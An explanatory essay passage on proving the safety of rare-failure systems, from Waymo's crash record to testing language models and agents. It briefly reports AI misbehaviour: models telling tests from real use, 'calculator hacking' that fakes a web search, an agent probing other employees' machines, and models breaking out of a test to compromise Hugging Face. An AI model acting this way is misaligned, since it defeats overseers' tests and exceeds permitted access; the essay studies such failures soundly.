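Unlike reactors, a fleet of cars can gain experience very quickly. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million.

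Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer still. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the 100 test cars would take roughly 500 years to drive that far. If it were only 5% lower, the study would need 215 billion miles. Less severe harms are far easier to assess because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without any reported injuries would be enough to show that the cars at least match the human rate of reported injuries.

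Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate that driverless cars were safe before they went on sale. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that their argument leaves out the confidence developers already have from precautions taken before a car goes on the road. That confidence is hard to quantify, as it is for aircraft software.

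### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs a commercial driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
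|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | about 437 | about 79 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even for serious-injury crashes, of which Waymo had only three, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which careful driving by the vehicle in front cannot always prevent.

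Independent researchers found a smaller but still substantial benefit. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

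The comparison has other limits. Waymo's figures cover ordinary streets but not freeways, and none of its cities in the study has much snow. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it cannot show how safe the latest one is. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, and empty cars have no occupants who could be injured. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. Since airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

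Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles without a death, and its cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, after other road users ran into them.

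Driverless cars may fairly soon have driven enough miles to show whether they reduce deaths. If they halve the death rate, about 1.1 billion miles would give an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, by Kalra and Paddock's method. Waymo drove more than 220 million miles in the 18 months to June 2026. At that pace it would pass 1.1 billion in about six years, and sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

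### Koopman's heavy tail of edge cases

A growing fleet will also meet more situations that its developers never prepared it for. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls these edge cases and defines them as anything under-represented in the car's training data. Koopman found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

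An edge case can also be an unusual combination of familiar things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, a driverless car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign by its pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

Koopman argues that the rare situations driverless cars meet have a heavy tail. Each is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they matter. If there are a million kinds, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles, a car will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. Over 271 million miles, a fleet would meet about 2,700, nearly all of them different. Even if engineers corrected every one perfectly, they would have dealt with less than 0.3% of the million kinds.

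Corrections don't always work either. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Koopman thinks companies have already accepted that they cannot train cars for everything, since they employ remote assistants to advise cars that are unsure what to do. This can work if a car recognises that it needs help, but machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must also understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and make the right decision. Koopman expects cars to need at least a decade to handle enough edge cases on their own, if they ever can.

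Waymo's record suggests that most edge cases do not injure anyone. By slowing down or stopping, a car can safely get through many situations that its software can't interpret. We also can't use Koopman's argument to predict how often a serious edge case will occur. He defines every mistake by a car without an equipment defect as an edge case, so the existence of mistakes is not evidence that the tail is heavy. But he is right that a dangerous mistake matters even when nobody is hurt, and that a larger fleet will repeat it more often.

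### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping and asking for help is a less effective precaution when every driverless car does it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power outage cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo's cars stopped mid-journey across the city.

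Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service and brought the cars back to their depots in stages.

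Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each request takes an assistant one minute. Ten assistants can answer 600 requests an hour, so they easily handle the 200 they receive. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, there will be 6,000 requests an hour, and the assistants can answer only a tenth of them. Testing one car at one traffic light without power would not reveal this overload.

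Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, observed that some cars were also blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller outages, and its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Those miles were good evidence about common hazards, which each car met separately, but poor evidence about large power cuts. A large power cut affects all the cars in a city at once, so it counts as only one trial however many cars there are. The crash figures also leave out some of the harm, since a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

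After the San Francisco outage, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and disrupt phone networks at the same time, so coping with another blackout would only partly show that the cars are ready for an earthquake.

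### What service can establish

Engineers can make a system very reliable before they can show how reliable it is. Waymo's cars could not have had such a low injury rate without good work before they went on the road, and most new airliners have been safe from the start. But none of the three records includes a new kind of system whose makers established a failure rate of one in a billion from tests and models alone. When such confidence has proved justified, it has been based largely on long experience with similar designs.

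How long it takes to gain enough operating experience depends on the kind of failure. A few hundred million miles of driving can be enough to tell whether driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets the cars already use, and a few billion may be enough for deaths. When one event can make many machines fail together, experience has to be measured by how often that event has occurred. The tsunami at Fukushima therefore counts as one trial, even though it affected three reactors, as does the city-wide power cut that affected hundreds of Waymo's cars.

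A system's operating record is also a good guide only while the system and its surroundings stay much the same. The 737's long record was a poor guide to the MAX because of one new function. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars will be safe in Phoenix after a minor software update, but much weaker evidence that a redesigned system would be safe in a city with snow.

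## Whether the argument holds for AI models used at very large scale

Language models accumulate operating experience far faster than aircraft, reactors or cars. People query them billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At that scale even very rare failures happen often, so developers could in principle measure them quickly, but only if somebody notices them.

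### A billion conversations a day

Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of 10 million. Before release, testers try 10,000 prompts, or messages to the model. They have a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure. After release, a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

If a model passes 10,000 test prompts without a failure, the formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion prompts a day, a model at that limit would give about 300,000 harmful answers daily. Testers could not use this result to tell whether a model would give 300,000 harmful answers a day, 100 or none.

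To support a rate below one in 10 million, testers need 30 million conversations without a failure. The service would have that many in 43 minutes, whereas a large airline fleet would need two centuries to confirm its own target. But the testers also have to judge every conversation. Suppose an automatic judge flags every harmful answer and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. If one conversation in 10 million is harmful, the judge will flag about 3,000 harmless conversations and three harmful ones among the 30 million. People could check 3,000 conversations for one kind of harm, but there are many kinds. If the judge also misses some harmful answers, the reviewers will never see them.

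Failures also bunch together, which an average of 100 a day doesn't show. If somebody publishes a "jailbreak", wording that gets round a model's refusals, thousands of people may use it within hours. Zhao points out that attackers choose their inputs in response to a system's defences, so a sample of ordinary use may be a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

### Why a model is harder to test than a program

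Zhao argues that the traditional definition of reliability still works for language models, but that every step in measuring it becomes harder. Engineers could check the A330's program against a written specification, but nobody can write down the right response to everything a user might ask a language model. Some questions have factual answers, but the right tone for an email depends partly on who is sending it.

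The people and models that judge answers also make mistakes. Human raters disagree with one another, and model judges tend to favour long answers and answers like their own. Comparing several judges will not expose a bias they all share.

Zhao's main claim is that reliability is a property of a model and a particular group of users together. In one study he cites, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model will fail on about 13% of them. For a user with those proportions reversed, it will fail on about 41%, so a single published score cannot be right for both users.

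Zhao therefore wants developers to state whose use a claim covers, which version of the service it applies to, what counts as one use and what counts as a failure. In his example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. If tests give an estimate of 1.8% but an upper confidence limit of 2.9%, the company should not accept the model. Zhao presents this as a research programme that nobody has yet tested as a whole. His threshold is 250,000 times higher than one in 10 million, so meeting it would not show how often the rarest failures occur.

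Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

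Small changes in wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the requests without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in eight million tries. For the riskiest of 25 rewrites, the estimate was 28%. A tester who tried only the original wording could have run a million trials without seeing a harmful response, and would have learned nothing about the risk from the rewrites.

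### Right once and right every time

Today's leading models are far more capable than these, but they are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The paper then calculated how often each model would get all four variants in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

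The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they met the stricter standard on only 86% of the families. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met it on 92%.

The drop is smaller than it would be if errors fell at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

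These weak spots are the same kind as the one in the A330's program. They are hard to find because failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family, it usually went wrong on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time.

Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced 11. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in separately written versions of one program.

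The exam cannot measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly. The team did not ask them to repeat the questions, so their consistency is unknown.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their November paper came out after that. Zhao adds that a service can change while its model stays the same, such as when the developer edits the standing instructions or the filters. Each change weakens the evidence from earlier use, as a new software release did for the A320.

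### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers cannot try enough prompts to see the rarest failures, so some researchers try to estimate how likely those failures are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with models of one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. They picked single words or word fragments that a model would produce with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They had measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and they then tried to estimate them from only 65,536 runs.

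One group of methods searched for inputs that made the model produce the chosen word, then used importance sampling to correct for the search. Another method could make an estimate without finding such an input. It split the model's internal state just before the answer into two parts, then paired the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the word was the share of these that would produce it. The method's weakness is that it assumes the two parts vary independently.

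Importance sampling gave the better estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in the alternative because it might still work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, addressed the same problem by estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the final event has a probability of one in a million, and a modest sample is enough to measure each stage. Their method was usually more accurate than recombining states, which tended to overestimate rare events. But they argue that a safety auditor may prefer an overestimate, since missing a danger can do more harm than a false alarm. Their models still had no more than four layers.

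In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied commercial models made by Anthropic. They estimated the chance that each test query would produce a harmful answer, which can be well above zero even if the model has never answered that query harmfully. They then examined how the highest of these chances grows as the number of queries increases.

Let pₙ be the level of risk that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the risk of the worst query among n. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n,

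−log(−log pₙ) = a + b · log n,

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues estimated the constants from the ten riskiest queries in a test and extended the line to larger numbers. According to the formula, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the risk by the same proportion. In the example below, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query produces a harmful answer |
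|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

If testers put each of the first 1,000 queries to the model once, they would almost certainly see no harmful answer. They could still learn from the forecast that a million queries will probably include one that often produces a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among as many as 90,000. In 72% of cases the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a given level of risk, and were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. An alternative method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more; as with loads on a structure, the bulk of the data did not reliably predict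 the extremes.

The forecasts are sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement in the example had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would have been 1 in 72 instead of 1 in 15. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of query as the testers, and the queries in the study came from another model. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword in most of their experiments, although a model can express the same information in many ways. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, but could not check it that far.

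Angell and colleagues developed a method that does not need a fixed sentence. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating each query, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the leading companies seldom share these with outsiders.

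Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only to send prompts and read answers, so they could study two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 prompts for an estimate. In these two models they measured a mild failure, answers that were far too long. They generated the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, so the operational profile, in Zhao's terms, is exact but does not describe any actual user. They warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

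### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a better source of prompts because it can use what its users really ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The company takes past conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Other models then check the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the company runs the same checks on real conversations and compares the two rates of misbehaviour.

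This method also helps with a problem that ordinary software does not have, which is that a model may behave better in a test than in use if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The standard tests often had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions. The model labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

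The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays usually predicted the direction of the change. For harmful content, they did so 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. They predicted the rates themselves less accurately. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

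The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test system and the real one, which they say they have since addressed. The F-22's laboratory tests may have missed the date-line fault for the same reason.

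Replaying past conversations also misses very rare failures. Before checking GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above about 3 in 100,000, the lowest rate they expected to detect. The prediction held, but in a service with a billion conversations a day, a failure just below that rate would happen almost 30,000 times a day. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for it, but this would not help if a new model's abilities led people to use it in ways that do not appear in old conversations.

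Agents, which are models that take actions with software tools, are harder to replay. An agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. Testing an agent on live systems could cause the harm that developers want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using past records and a copy of the relevant code. When another model had to pick the real session from a real and a simulated one, it was wrong almost half the time, little better than guessing. Even a realistic simulation cannot show how an agent will behave in a situation that the records do not contain.

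### Simpler guards around the model

If nobody can put a reliable limit on how often a model fails, engineers can try to reduce the harm its failures cause. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot support claims such as one failure in a billion uses, so these claims require a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible for AI, because a model's inner workings come from training on examples and are too opaque to analyse in detail. They would therefore place the AI inside a larger system whose safety depends on simpler parts, called guards, that engineers can check by conventional methods.

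Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices, and a short guard program blocks any payment above a set limit or to an account not on an approved list. As with the separate shut-off described earlier, testers could check the agent and the guard separately, which takes far fewer tests than checking them together. A guard this small is also a good candidate for formal proof.

However, the guard will not stop the agent from paying an approved supplier twice if both sums are below the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that guards need clear requirements, because a guard can block only what engineers have defined as wrong. Many guards also need AI. For example, a guard that stops a driverless car from hitting other vehicles needs AI to detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of protection, different kinds of AI that check one another, and narrow limits on where each part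 may operate. The results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest caution about having models check one another, since they may share weak spots.

General-purpose agents are the hardest case. It isn't possible to write a short list of forbidden actions for an agent that can write programs, browse the web and send emails, because the same command can delete a temporary folder or a customer's only records. A guard would need much of the agent's own understanding to tell which. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this objection. For general-purpose AI they rely more on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, but they concede that resilience is not enough when the harm would be irreversible.

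The objection is weaker when a guard only has to limit what the agent can reach. A simple program can give an agent a copy of a database instead of the original, or a spending limit of $100, without interpreting anything the agent does. These limits make the agent less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to loosen them.

### What agents did in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long, open-ended tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

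According to OpenAI, a model's persistence helps it solve difficult problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step, it will do so in about 0.1% of ten-step tasks but 18% of 2,000-step tasks. Testing only on short tasks would therefore make long ones look much safer than they are.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added a system that monitors the whole sequence of an agent's actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. To check the monitoring, it replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared, began exploring other machines, and tried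 unsuccessfully to access some that belonged to other employees.

The limited release worked as intended because it exposed the failures while only staff were using the model. The replay is weaker evidence because it covered situations that OpenAI already knew were troublesome. It shows that the safeguards work better on known failures, but it doesn't measure the rate of new ones.

Testing an agent can itself be dangerous. SiliconANGLE reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two other incidents, which it rated "critical", until months later. Any failure rate the company calculated in the meantime would have left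 them out.

Published incidents are also a poor basis for calculating a rate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of them probably from real use. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's reports about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often, because the companies may differ in how much they disclose. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

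Developers can also search real conversations for failures that nobody has listed. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then has other models check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the company's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. This way of finding precursors takes few resources, but because it depends on users being displeased, it would probably miss a convincing wrong answer that left the user satisfied.

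### What laws and company frameworks require

SiliconANGLE also reports that, according to OpenAI, neither the company nor the wider industry has a standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its first six reports under its own disclosure framework in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

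Legislators have concentrated on the gravest risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for signatories' reports, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. Signatories must also estimate the likelihood and severity of each major risk, but may do so in words instead of numbers.

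California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of such an incident.

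The developers' own frameworks mostly depend on what a model can do. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all committed the companies to stronger safeguards once a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's framework also calls for a review of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, before the release of a model that has reached such a threshold. Tests of ability are suited to detecting when a model reaches a threshold, because one success is enough to show that it can do something, but they do not measure how often the safeguards will fail.

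None of these laws or frameworks sets a maximum failure rate like the airliner limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The EU's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, come closest. They call for tests against probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but let developers choose the figures.

A single limit on the failure rate of all AI models would be hard to justify. Aviation regulators derived theirs from decades of accident records and could agree on what to count, because the loss of an aircraft is unmistakable. People do not agree on what counts as a serious failure by a language model, or whether to count failures per answer, per conversation or per task. Even a limit that sounds strict may allow a great deal of harm when models are used at this scale.

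Regulators could instead ask developers to publish a forecast for each type of failure before release and the measured rate afterwards, as Williams and colleagues recommend. Outsiders could then see errors such as the 21-fold one for calculator hacking and judge how far to trust the next forecast. This would work for failures that occur a few times in 100,000 conversations, if the developer's judges can recognise them. But the first evidence of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably come from the people it harmed.
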